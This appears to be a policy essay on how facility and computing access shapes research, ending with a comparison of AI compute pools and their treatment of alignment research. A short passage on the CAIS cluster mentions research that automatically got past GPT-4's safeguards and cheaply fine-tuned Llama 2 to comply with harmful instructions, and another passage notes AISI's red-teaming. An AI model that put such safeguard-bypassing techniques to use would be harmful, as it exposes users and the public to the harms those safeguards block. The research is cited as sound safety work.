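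Suppose the committee recommends 40 million units of computing for a project, half of them for work under the foundation's grants. If F is 0.8 and we ignore the size factor, a general cut of 5% leaves the project with 34.2 million units, or 85.5% of the recommendation. In a quarter when other people need more and the cut is 15%, the same project gets 30.6 million, or 76.5%.

Boudou and McKeon compared projects in the same field that started in the same year, adjusting for the amount of time recommended and the share of foundation funding. Their sample has 711 projects from 2015 to 2022, with an average of 6.4 papers each. The share of the recommended time that a project received was unrelated to its leader's seniority, type of university, earlier papers or earlier citations, as one would expect if the differences came mainly from how busy the machines were.

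Boudou and McKeon measured topics with software that picks out "concepts" from paper abstracts. The method is rough. For a paper on graphene sensors, it picked out "chemical sensors" but also "conventional reactive ion", a fragment of an etching method's name. They counted a concept as popular if many other XSEDE researchers had used it.

The table gives the estimated effect of receiving ten percentage points more of the recommended time, calculated from their regression coefficients:

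| Outcome | Average paper in the project | Most extreme paper in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of concepts | 7% lower | 16% lower (least popular) |
| Number of concepts | 4% more | 7% more (broadest) |
| Date when concepts first appeared | No clear change | 0.4 years later (newest) |
| Share of concepts new to the researcher | No clear change | 1.2 to 1.4 points higher (most exploratory) |
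| Citations | No clear change | 6% fewer (least cited) |

Projects with ten points more also produced about 9% more papers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Boudou and McKeon give 15% as their main estimate, but they seem to have taken a tenth of the 146% increase they calculated for going from none of the recommended time to all of it. Their model uses the logarithm of the number of papers, so the effect of ten points is e^0.0902 − 1, or 9.4%. They also write that the newest topics were about four years newer, but that figure too is for a change from none of the time to all of it. The estimate for ten points is about five months and is only weakly significant.

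The results for extreme papers are hard to interpret because the more papers a project has, the more unusual its most unusual paper will usually be, even if the researcher chooses topics as before. If novelty follows a bell curve, the most novel of six papers is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the most novel of seven is 1.35 above. The results for average papers are more convincing. Researchers with more time used less popular concepts, and more of them per paper, but did not clearly move to newer topics or further from their own earlier work.

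Another possible problem is that Boudou and McKeon combined each project's first award with all its renewals. New machines nearly eliminated the cuts in 2021, so a project still running then would have received a larger share of its recommended time overall. It would also have had more years to publish. Adjusting for the starting year does not remove this difference, and adjusting for the total recommendation probably removes only part of it.

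Even if the estimates are right, more computing may not have changed anyone's mind about what to study. A researcher may rank ten projects by preference, with the popular topics at the top, and complete seven with less computing time and eight with more. Boudou and McKeon acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this happened or researchers changed their plans. Either way, the eighth project is additional research.

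The estimate also suggests that moving computing time between fields could change how much each field publishes, even if no researcher switches fields. Suppose two fields each have 100 projects, and every project receives 85% of its recommended time and produces 6.4 papers. If the centre raises one field's share to 95% and cuts the other's to 75%, the first field's output rises from 640 papers to about 700, and the second's falls to about 585. The total hardly changes. This assumes that computing time has the same effect in both fields and that researchers can't make up lost time elsewhere. Boudou and McKeon expected researchers to have few alternatives, because many of the simulations were too large for a university's own computers.

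This is evidence about capacity rather than a committee's choices. XSEDE's committee reduced the average request by about a third, from 61.5 million units to 41.7 million, before the formula reduced it to 35.7 million. Boudou and McKeon studied only the formula's cut. XSEDE also did not offer extra time for particular topics. Researchers spread out in directions they chose themselves, so we cannot tell from the results how many would have moved towards a subject a director had chosen.

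### A new synchrotron in Shanghai

The Shanghai Synchrotron Radiation Facility opened in 2009. *Modernizing the Chinese Way* (Yang, Zhou and Cao, 2021) compares 117 disciplines whose researchers had used it with 135, such as mathematics and psychology, whose researchers had not. The data cover about 1.8 million English-language papers from 1998 to 2015 with at least one author in China. The study focuses on papers without foreign co-authors and counts a paper as high-quality if its journal had an impact factor above ten, meaning that the journal's recent articles averaged more than ten citations each.

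After 2009, the disciplines that used the synchrotron published 43.5% more high-quality papers than expected from the comparison. The average impact factor of the journals they published in rose by 0.208, or 14% of the sample's average. (The abstract gives 21%, apparently because 0.208 was read as a percentage.) Chemistry gained the most, and materials science, engineering and environmental science also gained. Physics and the life and medical sciences did not improve significantly, even though life scientists had received much of the beam time.

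The average seems to have risen too much for the synchrotron to be the only cause. If papers based on its data made up 1% of a discipline's output, they would need to appear in journals with impact factors about 21 points higher than the rest to raise the average by 0.208. That share is probably too high for most of the 117 disciplines, since the facility's users had published just over 6,000 papers by late 2021. Some of the rise could come from scientists who learned from the users. Yang and colleagues adjusted for government grants and for scientists returning from abroad, but Chinese chemistry and Chinese psychology could easily have diverged after 2009 for other reasons.

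Counting only papers without foreign co-authors can also overstate the gain. Before 2009, Chinese scientists often had to travel abroad or work with foreign teams to use a synchrotron. If a chemist stopped collaborating with a group in Japan and did the same experiment in Shanghai, the count would rise without any additional research. Yang and colleagues report that the share of papers using similar facilities fell after the Shanghai synchrotron opened, so some work probably did move there.

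They measured the facility's effect on how much researchers published and where, so a chemistry paper counted the same whether or not its author had changed topics. The difference between chemistry and the life sciences does suggest that a field can receive large amounts of beam time without a measurable improvement across the whole field. But some of the life scientists' results may have needed more than six years to appear in the data.

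### The site that nearly got Diamond

Governments tend to build facilities near good scientists, so research around a facility may flourish for reasons unrelated to it. To address this problem, Helmers and Overman (2017), in *My Precious! The Location and Diffusion of Scientific Research*, used the site that nearly got Diamond Light Source as a comparison. According to the 2013 version of their paper, the government had planned to build Diamond at Daresbury, near Manchester, next to the existing British synchrotron, but the Wellcome Trust, a charity paying 14% of the cost, preferred Harwell, near Oxford. The government chose Harwell in March 2000 after a fierce public argument. Because both places already had strong research groups, changes around Daresbury give some idea of what would have happened around Harwell without Diamond.

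In *Where top science gets done*, a summary of the 2017 paper, Helmers and Overman report that being near Diamond led scientists within 25 kilometres to produce about 11% more articles between 2000 and 2010. Some of the additional articles did not use the synchrotron, and Helmers and Overman attribute these to scientists learning from their neighbours. The growth came mainly from more scientists working in the area, and these were new scientists rather than established ones who had moved there.

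That makes it less likely that Diamond only rearranged British research. But a funder that paid for a young scientist's post near Oxford may have paid for one fewer somewhere else, and the young scientist would still count as new. Some of the 11% could also reflect a decline around Daresbury, whose old synchrotron closed in August 2008, just as the other site was gaining one.

This is another facility effect, mainly on where people do research. Scientists told Helmers and Overman that without Diamond they would have used synchrotrons abroad or could not have pursued their line of work. Only those who could not have pursued it were doing additional research, and it is unclear from the conversations how many there were.

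### Economists who never used the data

The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on individual firms and workers. Economists with approved projects generally had to analyse them in secure rooms called data centres, 31 of which opened around the country between 1994 and 2019. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, followed 10,060 empirical economists and compared those whose university gained a centre with those whose university had none.

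A centre added about 0.006 papers using the data per local economist per year, more than doubling a very low average of 0.005. Publications in leading journals rose by 0.023 per economist per year, or 18%. That is almost four times the increase in papers using the data, so most of the gain must have come from something other than direct use of the data.

Nagaraj and Tranchero tested this by leaving out everyone who had published with the data. The estimated gains were only 21 to 25% smaller. They appeared only among economists who cited research based on the data or had colleagues who used it. Nagaraj and Tranchero conclude that a centre made people aware of promising questions and methods. This is plausible, but an economist who writes more papers for any reason also has more opportunities to cite such research.

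Economists near a centre also became 9.3% more likely to work on topics associated with the data, such as labour markets and trade, with no significant increase in other topics. They used methods that imitate an experiment by comparing groups before and after a change more often, too. Of these studies, this one provides the clearest evidence that access drew researchers towards particular subjects, although the shift was modest.

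Universities had to apply to host a centre, and those that did may have been planning to strengthen empirical economics anyway. Several checks make this explanation less likely. Economists' output was not already rising faster before the centres opened, and theorists at the same universities did not benefit. Administrators said in interviews that openings depended on accidents of timing and on a wish to spread the centres across the country. The results also hold for economists at nearby universities that did not host a centre.

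This too is a facility effect, and it may not carry over well to a telescope. A new data centre could help labour economists without taking records away from anyone, because many people can analyse the same records at once. Astronomers who want to point Hubble at different galaxies have to take turns. However, the influence on colleagues suggests that counting only a facility's users could miss part of its effect on a field.

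### What ties scientists to a subject

Losing equipment can also show how it shapes research. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied 244 laboratory heads in Europe and North America who lost equipment or materials in about a hundred fires, floods and similar events. They excluded events in which people were hurt, and matched each laboratory head with a similar scientist elsewhere.

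The affected scientists published about 16% fewer papers than their matches, and the gap had not closed after 20 years. Output did not decline among department colleagues whose laboratories escaped damage, or among scientists who lost less than $100,000 worth of equipment, so the shock of the event does not seem to explain the result.

Recovery depended most on whether the scientists had made the lost equipment or materials themselves. Those who lost only things they could buy again soon recovered, but losing specialised instruments, animal strains or samples led to a lasting fall of about 24% in publications weighted by journal impact. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

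Scientists who lost specialised materials were also more likely to change direction. The share of keywords in their papers that were new to them rose by about five percentage points, though this was only weakly significant. Keywords are a crude measure, because almost nine in ten were new to the scientist even before the accidents. One scientist whose flooded laboratory had held DNA from critically endangered species described having to change the scope and direction of the research. Scientists in older laboratories changed direction most and recovered best. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that these scientists had stayed with ageing topics because of what they had already built.

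The accidents were close to random, but the type of laboratory affected was not random. Scientists in older laboratories may also have had more money and more collaborators, which could have helped them recover. The study covers scientists' own equipment, not shared facilities or committees. It is relevant because a scientist offered time for a new subject may have to leave behind years of specialised work, which beam time or computing time alone does not replace.

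*The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, estimates how much money it takes to overcome such ties. Myers examined how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for specified topics. He found that they needed substantial expected funding to move even to a slightly different topic. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a $1 million grant that one applicant in four wins is worth $250,000. Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could make up for their extra cost.

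If scientists value facility time in a similar way, a reserved share will attract few newcomers when the time is worth little to them or the odds are poor. Raising an applicant's chance from 10% to 20% doubles the expected time, but the applicant still has an 80% chance of preparing a proposal in an unfamiliar subject and getting no time. People who already work in the subject don't have to switch, so they are likely to apply first.

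### Who leads research with shared telescopes

Access may affect who leads research as well as what they study. *Who Uses Whose Telescopes?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) linked about 142,000 astronomy papers to the facilities their authors acknowledged. For each country, it counted the facilities hosted there, the papers that used them, and the papers it treated as led by that country, meaning those with one of the country's scientists as first or corresponding author.

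They measured inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has the same amount and close to 1 when one country has almost everything. It was 0.85 for both hosting and using facilities, but 0.91 for taking the lead role on papers. Chile and South Africa host telescopes that contribute to many papers, but their own scientists lead comparatively few of them. The United States once dominated the lead roles and now shares them with Western Europe, China, Japan and Australia.

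These figures do not show what caused the pattern. They cannot separate the effect of hosting a telescope from the effect of the committees that allocate its time. Chen and colleagues also counted a small telescope and a giant one as one facility each, and they missed papers that did not clearly acknowledge a telescope. They recommend national programmes for lead investigators and more investment in instruments and data processing. This advice is reasonable, but they did not test whether such programmes work.

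### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

None of these studies compares applicants who narrowly won time with applicants who narrowly missed it, which would be the most direct way to measure the effect of a committee's decision. XSEDE was poorly suited to such a comparison because it accepted about 70% of proposals each quarter, and most of the rest succeeded later.

Economists have made this kind of comparison for research grants. Jacob and Lefgren, whom Boudou and McKeon cite, found that winning a grant from the National Institutes of Health increased a scientist's publications only slightly. This may be because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Winning time at a facility might therefore have a larger effect at a telescope with no substitute than at a beamline that resembles several others.

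For this comparison, a facility would have to give researchers the names and grades of all applicants, including those it rejected, and identify every case in which the director departed from the ranking. If the director sometimes gave time to a promising project ranked below the cutoff, a simple comparison would mix the effect of getting time with the effect of being promising.

The researchers would then need to follow all the applicants' work for several years, whichever instruments they used. Otherwise a rejected Hubble applicant who studied the same galaxies with a telescope in Chile would look like one who had abandoned the subject. The researchers would also need each applicant's earlier papers, to tell a change of topic from a continuation. They would need a record of later applications too, because a rejected team that wins time a year later has been delayed, and after five years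 it may look much like a team that won at once.

Disagreement among reviewers would help, because if a second panel would often have reversed the decision, applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be similar in other respects. A partial lottery would be better still, since only chance would determine which applicants in the draw won access.

The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose researchers measure the share of each applicant's papers over five years that deal with the proposed subject, and that this share has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need this many applicants in each group:

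n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/10)² ≈ 141

If each of Hubble's eight panels supplied five proposals a year that narrowly won time and five that narrowly lost, the study would need about four years of decisions. It would need more if some people applied repeatedly, or if the researchers had to adjust for differences in grades near the cutoff. A single beamline with a few dozen proposals a year might never provide enough cases.

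Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure only what time does for the people who get it. It would not measure the net effect of favouring a subject, because someone else could have used each hour given to a narrow winner. To study a reserved share, researchers could compare proposals in the favoured subject that won only because of the reservation with similarly graded ones that lost in earlier rounds, before the reservation. In the other subjects, they would need to compare proposals that lost because of the reservation with similarly graded ones that won before it.

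They would still miss scientists who changed subject before applying because they had heard that time would be available, and students who chose the subject for the same reason. To find them, researchers would have to start following the whole field before the announcement, including people who never submitted a proposal.

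## How AI compute pools treat alignment research

AI compute pools are too new for a study that follows successful and unsuccessful applicants for several years. The main American pool opened in January 2024, and Britain formally launched its most powerful AI supercomputer in July 2025. But their operators have published detailed rules, from which we can infer what each pool favours. For a few months in 2024, the American pool gave research on safe AI priority over other subjects. Since then, the main public competitions have listed it among many subjects or not at all. Alignment researchers who want priority have mostly had to turn to charities, or to a fund that the British government runs with private partners.

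### The American pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States access to computing, data and AI models provided by government agencies and companies. It began as a pilot under President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and its first call for proposals had the same theme. The NAIRR Pilot especially sought five kinds of research: testing AI systems; making them more accurate and reliable while controlling bias; making them more private and easier to interpret; protecting them from attackers trying to fool them; and finding ways to ensure that they respect "societal values" and safety guarantees. Projects in healthcare, the environment, education and other fields would "secondarily be considered".

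This theme is much broader than alignment research. For example, a project to make a hospital's image-reading software more accurate for under-represented patients would have qualified, though it has little to do with keeping AI systems under human oversight.

Other rules favoured teams that could start at once. Staff from the participating computing centres reviewed proposals of up to three pages, judging them partly on readiness and "potential for near-term progress". They expected projects to finish within six months. All results had to be open and publishable. This is reasonable for a public resource, but it could deter a team looking for new ways to make a model give dangerous instructions, because a full account of what worked would also help attackers.

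In May 2024 the agencies announced the first 35 projects, of which 27 would use computers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) and eight would use the Department of Energy's. The US Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions work on privacy and on the safety and security of language models, as well as projects to map permafrost damage from satellite images and to identify farm pests. It doesn't give the number of safety projects. The permafrost award suggests that reviewers treated the theme as a preference rather than a strict priority. They may also have run out of good safety proposals that suited a particular machine, since some of the computers were highly specialised.

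The priority lasted for one call. The next call opened on the day the agencies announced the first awards. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, the version of that call that Argonne's computing centre published, lists 13 focus areas. One covers AI safety, reliability, security and privacy together, and others include cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and AI for scientific discovery. An interpretability study therefore no longer had an advantage over an equally good farming study. Projects could now last 12 months, and reviewers considered new proposals every month.

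The pilot has since grown to over 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators. Neither source breaks down its total by subject. Even if all 35 of the first awards had gone to safety research, they would make up less than 5% of the projects so far. Under the first call, the pilot posted every project's title and abstract, so an outside researcher could count the safety projects, though the count would depend heavily on how broadly the researcher defined safety.

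In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for NAIRR and help turn the pilot into a lasting service. The award, about $7 million a year, pays for coordination, a national portal, training and user support, not for a new supercomputer. Bruch lists "AI interpretability, security and trust" among NAIRR's goals. The centre's deputy director describes it as aligned with the Genesis Mission. Alignment researchers still have a place in NAIRR, but neither announcement gives them priority over other applicants.

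### Britain's dedicated tracks

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of supercomputers for universities, public bodies and companies. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government promised to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030 and to allocate its time more deliberately. It criticised earlier rules for aiming to keep machines busy instead of backing the most important work. Under one of its new principles, "inclusivity, but not equality", anyone may apply but the government will not spread the time thinly.

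Outside researchers can apply through two tracks. A general track offers shorter projects to a wide range of users, and a mission-driven track supports subjects in the government's AI for Science strategy, such as fusion, materials and medicine. The government also guaranteed dedicated capacity to two of its own bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Sovereign AI Unit, and each decides how to use its share.

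AISI studies the risks of advanced AI models. The government expects it to use its computing to evaluate models, analyse the risks from the most advanced ones, and do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. This gives priority to an organisation instead of a subject, much as a synchrotron guarantees time to a partner. AISI does not have to convince a general committee every six months, and it can keep sensitive work in a secure environment.

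Alignment researchers outside AISI benefit from the arrangement only if AISI works with them or shares its results. The uses the government lists are also more about finding out how dangerous a model is than about making it do what people intend, although AISI has an alignment team too. The government guaranteed no specific number of GPU-hours, so it is hard to judge how much priority AISI gets.

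The Sovereign AI Unit, by contrast, aims to build up British AI companies and research. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave researchers a week to propose short projects in fundamental AI research, biology, materials, or defence and national security. The unit later offered computing time to six start-ups, and the government announced that it would have a right of first refusal on future investments in some of them. An alignment charity could not offer the unit such a right in return for computing time, because it has no shares.

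### The 2026 open access call, step by step

The most important recent competition for outside researchers is the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed on 17 July. It offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, but no money. The machine has 5,448 GPUs, according to *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funding agency. Those GPUs could supply at most about 48 million GPU-hours a year, so the call offered up to about a sixth of that.

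Applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours for a project of six or 12 months. The budget could support 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. The priority areas were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology; safety and alignment were not included.

UKRI first checks whether each application is eligible and within the scope of the call. University applicants must be lecturers or the equivalent, so a doctoral student needs a senior colleague to lead the project. Only research organisations can apply to do fundamental research. A small company doing industrial research must show that the computing makes up no more than 70% of the project's eligible costs. If the computing is worth £210,000, the company must spend at least £90,000 of its own money on other eligible costs. Non-academic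 organisations doing the same kinds of work face similar limits, which could be a problem for an alignment non-profit whose main cost is computing.

The applicants then review one another through distributed peer review, a method astronomers developed. In its guidelines for another AI competition, UKRI (2026) acknowledges drawing on the rules of ESO and the Volkswagen Foundation. Each applicant receives up to five proposals and has three to four weeks to rate them from one to five stars, with comments on each. The UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* bars reviewers from using AI tools to prepare their reviews. UKRI rejects the applications of people who miss the deadline or give consistently poor scores without good reason.

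UKRI divides applications into pools so that nobody's ratings can affect the ranking of their own proposal. Applicants therefore gain nothing by marking down a rival. UKRI achieves this without Merrifield and Saari's reward for accurate predictions, so applicants also have no reason to match their ratings to what they think everyone else believes.

Reviewers consider four things:

- how well the project fits a priority area and how credible its expected results are
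- its ambition and novelty, or whether it offers a significant opportunity that would be impossible without AIRR
- whether the team has used GPUs before and now needs more of them to make progress
- how the team will handle ethical questions

Asking whether a project would be impossible without AIRR is a way to look for research that would not happen otherwise. The criterion does not require this, though, because an ambitious and novel project can meet it even if the team could afford to rent the GPUs.

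After the reviews, UKRI places each application in one of three tiers. Each review pool has its own share of the budget, which goes first to top-tier applications and then to the middle tier. If applicants in either tier request more time than is left, a draw decides among them. Suppose a pool has 2 million GPU-hours. If top-tier applicants request 1.5 million, they all succeed, and 500,000 remain for the middle tier. If middle-tier applicants then request 2 million, the draw can give them about a quarter of that. But if top-tier applicants request 3 million, about a third of the requested time is not awarded, and the middle tier gets nothing.

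The draw makes sense because reviewers tend to agree so little. If each proposal gets five reviews, and the reviewers agree only as much as ESO's referees did, the average rating would have a reliability of about 0.59, so a difference of a quarter of a star could easily be noise. UKRI and the business and science ministry still make the final decision and could depart from the result.

Winners could start work from 24 August, 38 days after the deadline, whereas INCITE applicants wait about eight months. UKRI and the ministry may still pause any project for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", though they promise as much notice as possible. This could help safety research if, for example, AISI urgently needed to test a new model. It could also interrupt an outside alignment project, since projects outside the priority areas would be obvious ones to pause.

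### What the British priorities mean for alignment researchers

Alignment researchers could still apply to the 2026 call. AI for scientific discovery includes "development of novel algorithms and software tools", so a team with a new method for tracing a model's internal calculations could present it as a tool for scientists. If an application that relabelled alignment research in this way succeeded, the official figures would understate how much alignment research the pool supports.

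Earlier rules were slightly more open to alignment research. UKRI's Innovator route offered 2 million GPU-hours to AI projects of any kind, in requests of 50,000 to 150,000. Reviewers asked whether a project could advance the understanding of AI research and innovation, which an alignment project can do directly. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) invited projects in the government's science priorities, and an independent panel judged them. UKRI gave that competition 8 million GPU-hours and set a minimum request of 200,000. The 2026 call opened the science competition to much smaller projects but also put the Innovator route's topics under the heading of AI for scientific discovery.

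The choice of reviewers may matter as much as the list. Because the call was aimed at scientists in fields such as fusion and medicine, many reviewers probably came from those fields. They could judge whether an alignment project was clear and feasible, but few would know whether its method was new. ALMA's users made a similar complaint about how distributed review handles unusual subjects. A call with many alignment applicants would have more reviewers qualified to judge their projects, but a call that does not mention alignment is unlikely to attract many such applicants.

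The call's page, last updated on 28 September 2026, lists no winners, so we can't yet tell how alignment projects fared. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government has published a first evaluation of AIRR, by the consultants London Economics. The evaluation covers the facilities' setup and early operation, and projects from the open access call had only just begun by the autumn.

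A smaller British competition may eventually provide better evidence about additional research. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 of computing each from commercial providers, for about 20 projects. Assessors score "additionality", the difference that AIRR's support would make. But if far too many companies apply, officials filter applications on national benefit and the team's ability to deliver, then hold a ballot, so additionality would not be used when scarce places made it most important.

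The ballot would still be useful to researchers because the government expects both winners and losers to take part in surveys and interviews, which would allow something close to the comparison that most facilities lack. But with 20 winners and 20 losers, and the same spread in results as in the earlier Hubble example, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. It would also measure the effect on companies, not on alignment research.

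### Europe's first-come, first-served access

The European Union allocates AI computing time mainly by the size of the request and the kind of applicant. It owns shares in supercomputers across Europe through a partnership called EuroHPC JU. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes three industrial routes. Small companies and beginners can test a machine through the "Playground" route, for which EuroHPC JU checks only eligibility and technical feasibility, within two working days. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers more experienced companies up to 50,000 GPU-hours. Both routes are first come, first served. Larger projects are evaluated, and can receive up to 2.4 million GPU-hours according to IT4I (2025), the Czech national supercomputing centre. Together, the three routes can use up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's share of the machines' time, according to the ADR Association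 (2025), a European AI and robotics body. A separate route serves researchers and companies in EU-funded AI programmes. None of these descriptions gives alignment research any advantage, though an alignment start-up with a modest request could get time within days because its subject would not be compared with other applicants'.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI launched in July 2025, offers alignment researchers both money and compute. Its other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The fund started with more than £15 million. By the time the backers announced the first grants, they had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

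AISI's definition of alignment research focuses on human intent and oversight, so it is narrower than NAIRR's theme of safe and trustworthy AI. But the fund is open to researchers from almost any discipline, and its winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. AISI then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, including their "theory of change", an account of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and chose 60 to fund.

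About one in 13 applications to the fund succeeded, which is close to the odds for an hour on the Webb telescope. Most rejections came before the shortlist, and about 60% of shortlisted teams won grants. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and many applicants may have wanted them for salaries, so the strong demand doesn't necessarily mean that alignment researchers lack compute.

It can also provide cloud computing and credits for using companies' AI models. At the launch, the organisers announced up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. At an assumed price of £2 per GPU-hour, that would buy up to 2.5 million GPU-hours, less than a third of what the British open access call offered. But a team that wins a grant can also hire someone to run the experiments, while teams that win time on Isambard-AI have to find the money for staff elsewhere.

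Two of the funded projects show how hard it is to identify research that would not have happened without the fund. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They will apply their methods to AI systems, for instance to work out what a system should remember or forget about its users. The fund has brought two experienced people into alignment research if they would otherwise have written about auctions, but it has only funded their existing plans if they were going to study AI anyway.

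In the other project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test an algorithm for adjusting a model during training. Its behaviour is easier to predict, and they hope to use it to steer models towards safer results. They will also examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. An AI company could want the same research for purely commercial reasons. AISI evidently did not think this disqualified the project, and a strict rule against commercially useful work would probably exclude much alignment research.

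The fund's future is uncertain. When AISI announced the grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Established alignment researchers can wait for the next opportunity, but an economist or mathematician deciding whether to move into the field may not want to rely on money that a funder has offered only once.

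### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

A few charities provide computing directly. The best documented case is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that lends researchers time on 256 A100 GPUs, an older Nvidia model. Running continuously, these would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. The cluster appears not to have changed in size, since the centre's application form and its 2025 description of the cluster both list 256 GPUs.

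By the end of 2024, the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2024). In one well-known project, researchers found an automatic way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another team showed that a few hundred dollars' worth of training could make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. CAIS says such work would otherwise be "computationally prohibitive". That may be true for many university teams, but a paper that used the cluster might still have appeared without it, perhaps later or with smaller models.

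The cluster's figures also give a rough idea of how much computing safety papers need. If all the GPUs ran throughout 2024, the average was at most about 29,000 GPU-hours for each of the year's 77 papers. Some papers would have used more, and some probably used time from 2023. Even so, the average is well below the British open access call's minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours, and Isambard-AI's newer GPUs do much more work in an hour. A British team with a project of this size could combine several studies into one application, or use the Gateway route described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, which gives any AI project up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months.

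The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) could not give cluster time to everyone who wanted it. Its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, which is now closed, cites limited capacity and says the cluster is mainly for professors. By 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they had a grant for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. This spares CAIS from reviewing the science again, much as XSEDE relied on the National Science Foundation's grant panels. It also means that a new outside researcher whom Schmidt Sciences turns down for a grant cannot use the cluster either.

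Schmidt Sciences' 2026 programme covers the causes of misalignment in advanced AI systems, among other subjects, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Granted AI, a grant-search service, lists grants of up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. Applicants can ask for money to buy computing or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. Their choice might show which they value more, though the machines are available only when there is room.

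### The pools side by side

The table compares the main arrangements. "Money" means grants that researchers can spend on things other than computing.

| Pool or programme | Who decides | Alignment's status | Size | Money attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, first call | Staff of participating centres | Within the priority theme | 35 first awards | None offered |
| NAIRR, later call | Reviewers, every month | Within one of 13 focus areas | Over 800 projects in NAIRR so far | None offered |
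| AISI's track in AIRR | AISI | Within its safety and security mission | No figure given with the guarantee | AISI's own budget |
| British open access call, 2026 | Fellow applicants and a draw, then officials | Not a listed priority | Up to 8 million GPU-hours | None |
| EuroHPC's industrial AI routes | First come, first served for small requests; evaluation for large ones | No special status | Up to 30% of EuroHPC's time | None offered |
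| Alignment Project | AISI staff, expert reviewers and a board | The only subject | £27 million for 60 projects | £50,000 to £1 million each |
| CAIS cluster | CAIS, but new outside users need a Schmidt Sciences grant | Within machine-learning safety, its main subject | 256 GPUs | None from CAIS |

The differences in the last column probably affect who applies. Free GPU-hours are most useful to a team that already has salaries, software and a research question. Myers's study of medical scientists suggests that an economist considering alignment research is unlikely to switch fields for computing time alone. The Alignment Project can therefore attract newcomers whom GPUs alone would not. The CAIS cluster is better suited to helping existing safety researchers run larger experiments.

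The status column also doesn't show the large differences in what each organisation counts as safety. CAIS lists a project on detecting malicious Android apps among the papers its cluster supported. This is useful security research, but the danger comes from the people who write the apps, not from an AI system that ignores its users' intentions. The project would therefore be included in a count of the cluster's "safety papers", but probably not in a count of its alignment papers.

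CAIS's own researchers argued in a 2024 paper on "safetywashing" that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability and the computing used to train it. A team could win priority by promising a better score on such a test, then achieve it mostly by making the model more capable.

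## Designing an alignment share for a compute pool

Alignment research is harder to define than ultraviolet astronomy, and computing time is a less exclusive resource than time on Hubble. Hubble orbits are not for sale, but a team that a compute pool rejects can look up the price of renting the same hours elsewhere.

### How far the telescope comparison holds

In late November 2026, an hour on Nvidia's H100, a GPU similar to those in Isambard-AI, rented for about $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the smallest project in the 2026 British open access call would cost $147,500 and the largest $4.13 million. Some university groups could include the smaller sum in a grant application, but very few could raise the larger one. Free hours are therefore more likely to produce research that would not otherwise happen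 when the pool awards them in large blocks, provided the team has enough people to use them.

A GPU-hour is also a less stable unit than a night on a telescope. An hour on the B300, a newer Nvidia chip that does far more work, cost $10.85 in the same week. A pool that guarantees alignment researchers a fixed number of hours on old chips gives them less and less computing power relative to everyone else.

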